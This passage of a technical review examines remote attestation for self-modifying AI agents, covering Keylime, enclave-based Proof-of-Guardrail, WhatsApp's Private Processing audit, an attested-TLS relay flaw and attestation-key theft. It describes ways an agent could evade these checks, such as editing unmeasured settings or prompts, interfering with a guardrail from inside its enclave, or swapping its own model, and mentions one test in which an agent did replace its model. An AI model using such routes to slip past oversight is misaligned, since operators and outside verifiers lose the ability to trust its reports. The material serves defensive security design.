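The log also can't guarantee a file's current state, according to Keylime, because IMA hashes a file when a program uses it and hashes it again only if it detects a change. After an ordinary update to the protected layer, the old version may keep running until someone restarts it. If the new version has also run, the log contains both hashes and doesn't show which version is handling payments now. If an administrator later returns to the old version, IMA may not add a new entry, because it has already measured that version. A verifier therefore needs more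 than this log to rule out old versions.

The kernel can change in memory after the bootloader has measured it. ADMIN Magazine's *Detecting system compromise* gives the example of the tables the kernel uses to find the function that reads or writes each open file. These tables are part of the kernel's working state, so a hash taken at start-up doesn't cover them. One response is to measure more often, and MITRE has drafted a framework for repeating such checks while a system runs. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, hash an application's code again each time it calls an enclave, but their design assumes that nobody has modified the kernel since start-up. *PDRIMA* finds that all the IMA extensions it reviews rely on the same assumption.

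How much access an agent may safely have depends on Keylime's threat model, which allows an attacker full control of a machine's files and ordinary memory but assumes that the firmware, kernel and TPM remain sound. An agent confined to an ordinary account fits that model. If the agent can change the running kernel, the IMA log can no longer be trusted, even though the TPM will still sign reports correctly.

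### False alarms and misses in practice

The best evidence on how Keylime performs in practice is a case study by Ruffin, Wang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and IBM Research, *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice*, presented at the 2025 IEEE/IFIP International Conference on Dependable Systems and Networks. According to a summary by Sasaki and colleagues, unexpected operating-system updates made legitimate machines fail attestation. Ruffin's team also identified five vulnerabilities that let attackers avoid detection by IMA. Dynamically generated policies reduced these problems, but the approach still needs continuous online monitoring.

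The false alarms may matter more for self-modifying agents than the misses. Linux distributors publish their updates, so an automated tool can compute the new hashes before an update reaches a server. Nobody publishes an agent's edits in advance, so an agent that edits itself as often as Hope could cause several false alarms a day. The operator might then exclude more and more files from the check, which would gradually lose its value while still passing.

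### Attacks on TPMs and disks

Measured boot assumes that a TPM's registers return to zero only when the whole machine restarts. If only the TPM resets while the machine keeps running, its registers no longer describe the software in memory, and a signed report could match a start-up that never happened. Resetting a TPM on a separate chip this way generally takes physical access to the motherboard. A 2018 flaw, CVE-2018-6622, let software on the machine cause a reset without that access, through the way some firmware handled sleep mode. The fix was a firmware update from the manufacturer.

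A separate TPM chip also sends data over wires on the motherboard, where someone with physical access can read it. This mainly exposes secrets that the TPM releases, such as a disk encryption key. The attestation key doesn't travel over these wires, so reading them doesn't let anyone forge a report. TPM 2.0 supports encrypted communication, and since 2024 the Linux kernel has had an option to encrypt and authenticate its own traffic with the TPM. This option also helps the kernel detect an unexpected TPM reset.

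Many processors avoid the exposed wires by running the TPM as firmware inside the processor. This design depends on the processor accepting only the manufacturer's firmware. *faulTPM* (2023) showed that an attacker with physical access can defeat this restriction on AMD processors and extract the secrets that the firmware TPM was supposed to protect. With the TPM's signing secrets, an attacker could make a false report look genuine. An ordinary software update can't fully fix the weakness because it lies in the hardware's resistance to physical tampering. A bank could still rely on such a TPM against a misbehaving agent, but would have little protection against an operator prepared to open the machine.

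IMA hashes a file, but the kernel may later read parts of it from the disk again without repeating the hash. Bohling and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the disk or its firmware can return different data on the second read. The machine then runs a program that IMA never measured, while both the log and the appraisal check show the approved hash. The attacker does not need control of the TPM or the start-up process. The researchers demonstrated the attack with a modified virtual disk, a component that a cloud host controls. Dm-verity and fs-verity both address the problem because they check the data on every read.

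Rented machines have a further weakness because their TPMs are often virtual. Physical TPMs are backed by manufacturers' certificates and a certification programme, but according to the Keylime project, virtual ones have no such programme. A customer typically has to trust the cloud provider's assurance that a virtual TPM behaves correctly. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* moves the virtual TPM into an enclave that the host can't access, and Keylime needed to change only how it checks that the TPM is genuine. The customer then trusts the processor's maker instead of much of the provider's software.

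### Flaws in Keylime itself

The verifier and registrar are ordinary software and have had serious bugs. In November 2025, Red Hat disclosed CVE-2025-13609, a flaw in which the registrar accepted a new registration that paired an existing machine's identity with a different TPM. An attacker could use this to take over another machine's identity. GCVE (2025) lists several Red Hat updates that address the flaw.

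A second flaw in the registrar, CVE-2026-1709, became public in February 2026. Since version 7.12.0, the registrar had not required client certificates for administrative requests. As Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1709* explains, anyone with network access to it could list the monitored machines, delete them from the registrar and retrieve their public TPM data. Red Hat rated the flaw critical. Keylime's developers fixed it in versions 7.12.2 and 7.13.1, according to GitHub's *Duplicate Advisory* (2026).

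CVE-2026-6420 is rated only medium severity, but it is probably the most relevant to self-modifying agents. Vulners' *CVE-2026-6420 Keylime* describes a verifier that used a fixed number instead of choosing a random one for each request, so a machine could pass with an old report from before a change. The attacker needs root access on the monitored machine. In a conventional data centre, an attacker with root access has usually done most of the damage already, but an agent might have that access from the start because its operator gave it too many permissions.

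All three flaws were on the verifying side, so even a perfect TPM would not have prevented them. An outside party that accepts the operator's Keylime verdict must also trust the operator to run a corrected version with an honest policy. The outside party could run its own verifier or ask for the evidence behind past verdicts. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes an extension that stores this evidence in a tamper-resistant log, along with the policies and TPM keys in force at the time. If someone later discovers that the registrar was compromised, an auditor can use the log to identify which past results depended on the affected keys.

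## Proof-of-Guardrail, which attests the filter around an agent

Keylime's evidence is only as trustworthy as the kernel that gathers it, and on a rented server the host controls the software beneath that kernel. With an enclave, a verifier has to trust much less of this software. In most designs, the processor isolates one program or virtual machine from the rest of the host, measures what it loads there, and signs a report with a key that the host's software can't read.

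Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use an enclave to attest a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them. They worry that developers will advertise a guardrail but skip it or run a weakened version. Users of a remote agent can't detect this, and developers rarely want to publish their prompts to prove that the guardrail is running. Proof-of-Guardrail therefore hashes the public guardrail but not the private agent. This was meant to keep the agent secret, but it also lets the agent change without altering the hash.

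### What each kind of enclave isolates

| Kind | What it isolates | What it measures | Who signs the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One process | The process's initial memory | An enclave supplied by Intel, with a key that Intel certifies |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The machine's initial state, plus later events that software records | An enclave supplied by Intel, with a key that Intel certifies |
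| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The machine's initial memory | A security processor on the chip, with a key that AMD certifies |
| AWS Nitro | A virtual machine | The kernel, start-up files and applications | Amazon's hypervisor, with a key that AWS certifies |
| Nvidia H100 | Work on a graphics processor | Firmware, driver and security mode | The graphics processor, with a key that Nvidia certifies |

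Agents are easier to run in a virtual machine than in SGX, because a virtual machine can run an ordinary operating system with its interpreters and command-line tools. If an agent's model runs on a graphics processor, that processor must supply an attestation report too. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the verifier checks the processor's driver and firmware against reference values from Nvidia.

Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, finds that SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all measure an enclave's initial contents, so an agent's later edits don't appear in those measurements. TDX also has four registers that software can update while the enclave runs. A protected layer could extend one of them with the hash of each edit it accepts, as measured boot does with each start-up stage. The verifier could then replay a log of the edits against the register,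 but it would still have to judge every edit.

The kinds also differ in how much they require a verifier to trust the host. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's design treats the host's hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, as hostile. But the design also assumes that whoever houses the server won't physically attack the chip, and in a cloud, the company that houses the server is typically the one that runs the hypervisor. Researchers have since stolen attestation keys from such hardware. The host can also pause or stop the virtual machine at any time, even without attacking the chip.

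With Nitro, the verifier has to trust the hypervisor because it both isolates the enclave and issues the report (AWS, *Cryptographic attestation*). Jin and colleagues, who built their prototype on Nitro, list this trust among their assumptions. Sahara AI's project page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, is therefore wrong that a hypervisor can't forge the report. The assumption is weakest when Amazon runs the agent itself.

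### One message from user to verification

The prototype's agent is OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs tools and answers messages on its owner's behalf. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. A public wrapper program, f, contains the guardrail g and its settings. Amazon's hypervisor measures f when the enclave starts, and the developer loads the private agent A afterwards, so the measurement m depends only on f. If x is the user's message, the response is

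r = g(x, A)

and the wrapper commits to both with a hash:

d = Hash(x, r)

The signed report carries m and d.

Suppose a Telegram user asks the question from Jin and colleagues' demonstration, whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched token. The wrapper runs a small server inside the enclave, and OpenClaw can reach a model only through this server. The server applies the guardrail to the message, forwards it to GPT-5.1 over the internet, and checks the tool calls and answer that come back. The wrapper then hashes the message and answer together and requests a report.

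The user receives the answer with the report and checks that the signature leads back to AWS's root certificate, that m matches the measurement of the published wrapper, and that d matches a hash they compute from the message and answer. If all three checks pass, the published wrapper produced this answer to this message. The user can do this offline, without seeing the agent's prompts.

Unlike this design, the Telegram version lets the agent decide when to request a report. It also hashes only the answer, so the report doesn't establish which question the answer belongs to. The published sample conversation shows why users should compute the hash themselves. The agent's summary describes the answer above it as the exact text in the report, but the answer in the report begins with different words. This may be a mistake in preparing the example, but a user who relied on the summary, which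 includes the line "tee_verified: true", wouldn't have noticed the mismatch.

A bank would need stricter checks than the ones Sahara AI lists. Sahara AI's instructions compare only the measurement called PCR2, which covers the applications but not the kernel or start-up files. A careful verifier would also compare the Nitro report's separate measurements of the kernel and the whole image. The sample report has a timestamp but no random number from the user. AWS lets an enclave include a random number, and a bank would require one for each payment order.

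### Where the expected measurement comes from

Sahara AI suggests that the user either compute the expected measurement from an enclave image that the developer releases or rebuild the image from source code. A user who takes the developer's image without inspecting it is trusting the developer, whom the proof was supposed to check.

Rebuilding is safer, but it works only if the same source code always produces the same image, which is rare. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 enclave deployments and could reproduce the measurements of only ten, three of them using unpublished information from the developers. For 88 deployments, they couldn't find both source code and a measurement to compare it with. Some of the technical obstacles were mundane, such as a build tool that writes the time into the program. Only one of the twelve developers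 they interviewed described reproducible builds as a priority.

Nitro has this problem too. Amazon's standard tool generally doesn't build reproducible images, according to Imamura, who used other software to rebuild one in under seven seconds. That enclave was very simple, and a guardrail with many dependencies would take longer. Still, one outside expert could rebuild each release of the wrapper and publish the result for everyone else.

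### What the tests measured

Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a random byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. This is good evidence that they implemented the checks correctly, though hashes and signatures were always likely to catch such changes. No trial involved an agent trying to get past the guardrail or an attacker with access to the hardware. By design, verification would still have succeeded if the private agent had been changed.

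The enclave added 25% to 38% to the time for guardrail checks and responses, mostly because of encryption and network proxies. These percentages are rough because response times varied widely between messages. The safety filter, for example, took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. Producing a report took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took five. The choice of guardrail can affect the delay more than the enclave does. Loki, a fact-checking program that searches the web for evidence on each claim, took 16 seconds outside the enclave and 20 inside it, while writing the response took about two.

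The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw. Nitro needs a larger machine because it keeps the guardrail and all its dependencies in memory. A bank's customer would hardly notice the difference of about $130 a month, but the owner of a hobby bot might.

The guardrails' own accuracy is the most worrying result. The safety filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe examples in a set of chatbot conversations, and only 59% of the examples it flagged were in fact unsafe. The F1 score combines the two figures:

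2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

Loki scored 0.76 at identifying false claims, where a perfect filter would score 1. Jin and colleagues weren't trying to improve guardrails, and a developer could use a better guardrail with the same wrapper. But with Llama Guard 3, a user could easily hold a valid proof for an unsafe response that the filter missed.

Llama Guard 3 also ran outside the enclave. The wrapper reached it through OpenRouter, a commercial service that provides access to many models, so the measurement covered the code that called the filter but not the filter's weights. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but not which weights the service is using. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust outside services.

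### An agent that edits itself behind the filter

A self-modifying agent could change freely behind the wrapper, which does the job of Exo's protected layer and adds a report that an outsider can check. This works only while the agent stays outside the measured part and can't run commands in the wrapper's space. If the agent could run commands there, it might interfere with the guardrail, and the report would still carry the approved measurement from launch. Jin states the same assumption in *ClawGuard*, a post introducing the prototype.

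Jin and colleagues suggest loading the agent only as text that can't execute, such as prompts, and fixing every vulnerability in the wrapper. Text-only loading would suit an agent that revises its instructions, but it would rule out the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also goes against the direction of the field, since *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* notes that frontier coding agents now generate parts of their own harness code. In the prototype, OpenClaw and the guardrail share an enclave, so an agent with command-line tools would need very careful confinement.

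A designer could instead run the agent's code in a separate virtual machine and make the wrapper its only route to the model and the outside world. On AMD hardware, one virtual machine might be enough. *SoK* (2025), a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, describes how an owner can divide the machine's memory into four privilege levels that the hardware keeps apart. The wrapper could run at a more privileged level than the agent. Jin and colleagues tested neither arrangement, but either would probably suit a self-modifying agent better than a ban on executable code.

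Of the three safeguards, protected files benefit most, because the measurement covers the guardrail's code and settings. A guardrail could also count payments, but a Nitro enclave has no permanent storage, so a restart would erase the count. Two copies of the wrapper would also count separately. The report identifies the enclave and can identify the server it runs on, so a bank could notice a new enclave and suspect that the count was gone, but the report wouldn't show the earlier count.

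Each report in the audit record covers a single response and doesn't establish that the agent did nothing else. A bank that refuses any order that lacks a valid report can be confident that every order it accepts went through the guardrail, but the bank learns nothing about orders the agent sent to other banks.

### Proof of execution without proof of safety

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise Proof-of-Guardrail as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and a guardrail has to be public for users to recognise its measurement, so a malicious developer can study it for weaknesses. In their example, a developer finds a way around the guardrail and has a financial news agent give false advice, while the proof remains valid. Such a proof could do harm if it made users less careful. Wilde and colleagues similarly criticise developers who treat enclaves as a "security badge".

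As a remedy, Jin and colleagues propose that verifiers accept only guardrails and wrappers that count as best practice. Researchers and users would decide what qualifies through shared benchmarks and deliberate attempts to break the candidates. This seems sensible, since few users will read a guardrail's code. But someone would also have to withdraw a measurement once a guardrail turned out to be weak, and Jin and colleagues don't propose a procedure for that.

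*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests a way to get evidence about the private agent itself. A language model in an enclave could inspect the agent's secret code, which would never leave the enclave, and issue a score tied to the code's hash. A self-modifying agent would need a new score after every edit to its code.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting actions instead of code. Its system, AEGIS, checks whether the actions it observes on a shared computing cluster satisfy constraints derived from the agent's authorised job. The check doesn't depend on how the agent has rewritten itself, but it requires observing every relevant action and having constraints that describe the job well. This is easier for a fixed computing task than for a general assistant.

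### Attesting test results and a model's history

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to attest a model's score on a safety test. The model's provider and an auditor each send encrypted material to an enclave, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the score in a public log, with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. When a user later sends a prompt, another enclave confirms that it has loaded the audited model and issues a report linking the prompt, the response and the score. An optional first step attests that a compressed model came from a particular full-size one.

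Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Nitro, without a graphics processor. It answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. It was about 100 times slower and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor without an enclave with the graphics processor. They expect enclaves with graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

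An attested score is useful if an agent replaces its own model, as one did in Irregular's test, because the new model's hash wouldn't match and the enclave would refuse to load it. But the audit covers only the model, not the harness. Harness edits alone greatly improved the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding score, and they could presumably change an agent's safety as much while the attested score remained formally valid. Auditing the harness too would mean repeating the tests after each edit, whereas Proof-of-Guardrail needs no new test when the agent changes.

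*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests properties of a model, including how it was produced. The system combines a TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 and signs hashes of an operation's inputs and outputs. When a developer trains a model further, the report covers the original model, the new data, the settings and the resulting model. Several reports can form a chain, so an agent that retrained itself could show a verifier each step from the approved model to the current one. The verifier would know which data the agent had used, but would still need tests to learn how the new model behaves.

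The system hashes each training record, along with its position, as it reads it. This prevents the host from presenting one version of the data for measurement and another for training, which would exploit a gap similar to the one Bohling and colleagues used in IMA. Hashing added at most 2.3% to the running time of further training. The overhead is far larger for proofs of isolated prompts because the system also hashes the model's weights, which are 15 gigabytes for Llama-3.1-8B. With that model, a test on single prompts took 43 seconds instead of 15, but a session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds instead of 227.

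A session proof also covers the whole conversation in order, so removing an earlier exchange would change the hash. This makes it closer to an attested audit record than a proof for one response is. However, the hash covers only the prompts and the model's responses. If a response contains a payment order, the proof doesn't show whether the agent's tools made the payment or how many times.

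## WhatsApp's Private Processing, its audit and the relay flaw

Most of these enclave designs are research prototypes, but WhatsApp's users already rely on a similar system called Private Processing. WhatsApp encrypts messages from end to end, so its owner, Meta, can't read them. Some AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, need a larger model than a phone can run, so Meta runs the models in enclaves designed to keep the messages secret even from Meta. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced the system as an optional feature.

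Private Processing is a useful precedent for self-modifying agents, even though it doesn't edit its own code, because the phone, like the bank in the earlier example, has to check whether a machine that belongs to someone else can be trusted.

### What the phone checks before it sends anything

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last revised in October 2026, describes how a request works:

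1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the user.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address.
3. Meta's servers choose a virtual machine protected by AMD SEV-SNP, and the phone sends it a random number.
4. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys for this connection and obtains an attestation report. The report covers the virtual machine's measurement, the new public key and the phone's random number.
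5. The phone checks the report. Only if it is valid does the phone send the messages, encrypted so that only the chosen virtual machine can read them.

The measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, its start-up options and a small initial file system. That file system contains the hash of the main file system, and software there checks the applications, models and prompts that load later. The models run on Nvidia H100 processors in separate virtual machines, which attest to the first virtual machine in the same way.

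Meta releases a new base image about once a week, so a fixed reference value in the app would soon be out of date. Instead, Meta submits the hash of each release to Cloudflare, which records it in a log and signs it. The phone accepts any measurement with a valid and recent signature, unless the measurement is on a list of withdrawn releases. The software can then change without an update to the verifier, which would also help with self-modifying agents. But Cloudflare's signature only shows that Meta disclosed the hash, not that anyone reviewed the software.

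Meta also has to limit how often each person uses the service without learning who is asking, so it gives each user a limited number of anonymous credentials a day, each valid for a limited number of requests. The enclaves keep no data between sessions, so they couldn't track each person's usage themselves. A bank could do something similar by issuing an agent 100 single-use payment tokens a day. Rolling back the agent wouldn't make a spent token valid again, because the bank would have its own record. Such a limit doesn't depend on attestation, but it covers only payments through that bank.

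Private Processing can't serve as a model for keeping an audit record, because Meta designed the enclaves not to retain requests and an agent's auditor would need a lasting history.

### The audit by Trail of Bits

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. Six consultants did a combined 12 weeks of work in February 2025, with access to the source code and working machines. They considered attacks by Meta's own staff and by outsiders, but did not physically attack the hardware.

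The final audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, August 2025), lists 28 issues, eight of high severity. Meta fully fixed 16 issues and partly fixed four, including two of high severity. It left the other eight, which were low-severity or informational, unfixed and explained why. In April 2026, Trail of Bits drew general lessons from the audit in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

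NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) states that a second firm spent 115 person-days on a separate review. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that this review found 21 issues and that both firms found the system lacked a freshness guarantee.

Four of the high-severity flaws the audit found could occur in almost any attestation system. Each would have let an attacker read users' messages while the phone accepted the attestation report as valid.

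**Settings loaded after measurement.** When a virtual machine started, it copied settings from a disk image that the host supplied and the measurement didn't cover. One of the settings files could make a program load extra code with full administrative rights, so anyone who controlled the host or could change the image could have run their own code inside the enclave. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of settings from this file, and each value can contain only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, up to 50 characters in total.

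**Hardware tables left out of the measurement.** An operating system reads tables that describe the machine's hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the system runs as it starts. In a virtual machine, the host supplies the tables. A malicious host could have described a device that didn't exist and used it to reach the enclave's memory. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that checks the tables against an expected hash, and included that hash in the measurement.

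AMD issues firmware updates to fix security flaws, and each attestation report includes the update level that is running. The firmware writes this number itself, so a compromised old version can report a newer level. AMD's certificate for the attestation key also lists a level, which is better evidence because the key depends on the firmware version and old firmware can't produce the key for a newer one. WhatsApp's app didn't compare the two levels, so an attacker with compromised old firmware on a single AMD processor could have forged an acceptable report. The app now requires the levels to match and to reach a set minimum.

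The original reports did not prove freshness because they contained no random number from the phone, so the same report and key could serve any number of connections. An attacker who extracted an enclave's key once could have impersonated that enclave indefinitely from an ordinary computer. Stealing a key is difficult, but doing it once in a laboratory is much easier than doing it repeatedly in a working data centre. Meta fixed this by including the phone's random number in every report.

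The attacker's processor didn't have to belong to Meta either, because the app accepted any genuine AMD processor. Attestation keys taken from some of these processors were already available online. Meta has only partly fixed this. It now publishes a hash of each processor's certificate in a log, which helps outsiders look for stolen keys, but Hess and colleagues point out that the log doesn't establish that a listed processor is free from tampering.

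A less severe finding involved the virtual machine's check, which was supposed to compare models and prompts with their log entries before the main service started. When the auditors altered one of these files, the check failed and printed an error, but the service started anyway. Meta fixed this. Trail of Bits believes that testing with faulty components and malicious inputs could have caught many of the issues.

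### Images that outsiders can't rebuild

The log contains the hash of every release, but researchers also need to know what each release does. Meta publishes the software images as binaries, which are much harder to read than source code, and changing a single instruction could be enough to create a back door. Rebuilding the image from public source code would rule this out, but Meta's images weren't reproducible. At the time of the audit, someone compiled the bootloader by hand and Meta's systems fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues concluded that a single engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's security staff would probably never find.

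Meta has since automated its builds and now records the version and hash of each open-source component. It also rebuilt the part that runs the language model, using vLLM, a public project, as the base. These changes give Meta better control over its releases, but at the last fix review outsiders still couldn't reproduce the full images. Most of the deployments that Wilde and colleagues examined had the same problem.

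Meta also limits access, releasing software to "eligible researchers" and keeping models and system prompts private. It may withhold an image, typically for up to 90 days, if the image contains a security fix that a supplier hasn't yet announced. Base images expire after a few weeks, so some could go out of use before any outside researcher sees them. The auditors recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay or have an independent reviewer examine any image it must withhold.

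A self-modifying agent such as Hope would worsen this problem, because it changes far more often than Meta's weekly base image. Logging every version would at least leave a history to investigate after something went wrong.

### An agent that writes its own settings

An attacker would have had to tamper with the settings at Meta, but a self-modifying agent changes its own settings as part of its normal work. If its harness reads a prompt and a list of tools from files that the agent can edit, and the measurement leaves out those files, the agent's behaviour can change completely while its attestation report stays valid. Trail of Bits advises developers either to measure every piece of data an enclave loads or to treat it as potentially hostile.

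Meta's fixes illustrate both approaches. Measurement suits a setting the agent should never change, such as the maximum number of payments. For a setting the agent may change, the protected layer could enforce a narrow range. For instance, it might let the agent choose how many times to retry a failed request, but reject any number above ten. The verifier then wouldn't need the current value, because the measured code would keep it within limits.

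This works poorly for prompts, because a text made entirely of ordinary words can still redirect a model. Meta treats prompts more like software and includes a log signature for them in each attestation report. A self-modifying agent could do the same, but someone would still have to review each new prompt.

The hash that Meta logs for a folder of prompts covers the files' contents but not their names. In an example from Hess and colleagues, renaming the files makes the system use the prompt for short conversations on long ones, without changing the hash. Meta left this unfixed, arguing that these folders can't introduce unmeasured code and that its internal reviews make an attack less feasible. An agent that reorganises its own files could cause the same problem by accident, so a measurement of its settings should include file names and locations.

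### A valid report for the wrong connection

An attestation report can be genuine, fresh and complete but still fail to protect the user if the user's connection ends at a different machine from the one the report describes. Private Processing uses attested TLS, which adds an attestation report to TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. A TLS connection opens with a handshake. The two sides exchange random numbers and temporary public keys and derive shared secrets, and the server proves that it holds a particular private key. Private Processing sends the report during this handshake.

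*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) describes how an attacker between the phone and the enclave can pass the phone's random number to the enclave, receive a genuine report and hand it to the phone. The random number shows that the report is new, but not that the phone's connection ends inside the enclave. If nothing else ties the report to the connection, the phone accepts the attacker's machine as the enclave. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that the attacker could forward the request to the genuine service and return its answer, so the user might notice nothing.

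This relay attack is harder if the report also covers the server's public key, because the attacker must then hold the matching private key. According to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker might extract the key through physical access to the server or through flaws that leak secrets from a running processor. The attacker must also be able to intercept or redirect the connection, which would be difficult for an outsider but easy for the company that runs the servers.

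If a relay succeeded against a bank, the bank would accept payment orders from an unmeasured program while holding a valid report from the approved harness. Those orders would bypass the payment counter in the protected layer, even if the counter worked perfectly.

### What ProVerif found

Sardar and colleagues tested ways of tying the report to the connection with ProVerif, a program that analyses mathematical models of security protocols. It assumes that the encryption itself is sound and looks for ways in which an attacker on the network could break a stated rule. The rule for attested TLS was

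∀ ev, x, y: Client(ev, x) ∧ Server(ev, y) → x = y

Here ev is the attestation report, x is a secret of the connection on which the client accepts it, and y is the corresponding secret of the connection on which the server issued it. The rule requires x and y to be equal for every report. If they can differ, the client could accept a report that the server issued on a different connection.

The researchers applied this rule to three secrets that TLS produces in turn: the shared secret from the temporary keys, the key that protects part of the handshake, and the key that protects the data sent afterwards. The data key is the most important, because it protects the actual messages or payment orders. Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, gives results for seven existing methods and the researchers' own proposal:

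| What the report includes | Tied to the shared secret? | Tied to the handshake key? | Tied to the data key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random number from the client, the server's public key, or both | No | No | No |
| A value computed from the client's opening message, alone or with the items above | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers' proposal | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the methods ties the report to the data key. A report sent during the handshake comes before the server has finished proving its identity, and the researchers doubt that any such method can solve this problem without further assumptions.

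The analysis covered Meta's system, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI and a prototype adopted by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Sardar and colleagues list Meta's system as using only the client's random number, which Meta had added to fix the missing freshness. But Meta's white paper and the audit both describe reports that also cover the server's public key. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), a message to an internet standards group, lists that combination as vulnerable too. It adds that any method using the public key relies on the private key staying secret.

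Meta's virtual machines create a new key for every connection, so an attacker exploiting the flaw against WhatsApp would presumably have to extract each key during its handshake. That is much harder than stealing a single key, which would have been enough before the audit. The flaw still matters because attestation should limit the damage when a key leaks, and in these designs it doesn't.

The auditors had found that the reports weren't fresh, but they didn't identify the relay attack. Tjaden Hess, one of the auditors, told the researchers that the review hadn't used formal methods such as ProVerif. Audits and formal analysis complement each other, since modeling the handshake wouldn't have revealed the unmeasured settings file.

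### The CVE and the vendors' responses

CVE-2026-33697, published in March 2026, covers less than the research does. NVD applies it to Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware, and doesn't mention Meta, though Sardar lists Meta's system under the same number. At publication there was no patch or complete workaround. The entry recommended keeping firmware up to date, checking every available field in the attestation report and, where possible, having both sides attest with certificates from a recognised authority.

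The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar points out that this is higher than the scores of several published attacks on enclave hardware, and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of the technology. The comparison is somewhat misleading because the relay makes a stolen key more useful but often depends on a hardware attack to obtain it.

The researchers first contacted a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the problem in February 2026 and issued a security advisory in March. In July, Privasys confirmed that the flaw affected two of its libraries, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project declared its prototype vulnerable and archived it. Sardar's timeline, which runs to the end of July, has no entry for a response from Meta. Meta's white paper still described attestation during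 the handshake after its October revision.

### Attesting during or after the handshake

The flaw has become part of a debate at the Internet Engineering Task Force about how to standardise attested TLS. Attesting during the handshake lets the client refuse a bad server before the connection opens. One proposal for doing this was withdrawn by its developers in July 2026. Two others, which combine attestation during and after the handshake, were still active in August.

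Sardar argues for attesting only after the handshake. By then both sides have the data key, so the report can be tied to the connection that will carry the data. A client that needs only one check can make it immediately after connecting, before it sends anything sensitive. Sardar also argues that most uses need repeated attestation, which has to happen after the handshake anyway, so an earlier check adds complexity without a security benefit.

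Sardar co-wrote the rival proposal for attestation after the handshake, so this is the view of an interested party. But other participants in the standards work have reproduced the relay results. Trail of Bits also recommends tying attestation to a value derived from the handshake, and gives Sardar's proposal as an example.

Gu and colleagues developed an alternative called TLSLatch, which works with existing applications and TLS software. It attests that the server's temporary key for the current connection came from inside the enclave, and it holds back the client's data until that check succeeds. An attacker would therefore need more than a stolen long-term server key to impersonate the enclave. In their tests, small requests took 57% to 66% less time than with a design that nests one encrypted connection inside another.

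The case for repeated attestation is especially strong for self-modifying agents, because an agent might edit itself many times during a single connection to a bank. Even if the bank relied only on the protected layer, it would need a new report whenever that layer's settings changed, and the report would have to be tied to the connection that carried the next payment order.

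## TEE.fail and the theft of attestation keys from trusted hardware

A relay attack misuses a genuine attestation report, but someone who steals an attestation key can sign a report for software that never ran. Keys from some AMD processors were already available online when Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system. Since September 2025, researchers have shown that stealing these keys is cheap on current Intel servers and possible with software alone on one generation of AMD processors.

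### What a stolen key can sign

A thief with the key passes all four of the verifier's checks in the bank example. The certificate is real because the chip maker issued it for this key. The signature is valid, the random number is the one the bank just sent, and the measurement is the approved one, which the thief can copy because publishers don't keep it secret. The program that sends the payment orders could be a different harness without a payment counter, protected files or a log.

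Reviewed code, reproducible builds and measured settings don't help here, because a forged report can contain any hash the thief likes.

Intel and AMD store their keys differently. On Intel servers, a single certified key authenticates the keys that sign both SGX and TDX reports. The enclave that holds it runs on the main processor and keeps its data encrypted in the server's ordinary memory. On AMD servers, the chip's security processor derives the signing key.

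### Keys from fully updated Intel machines

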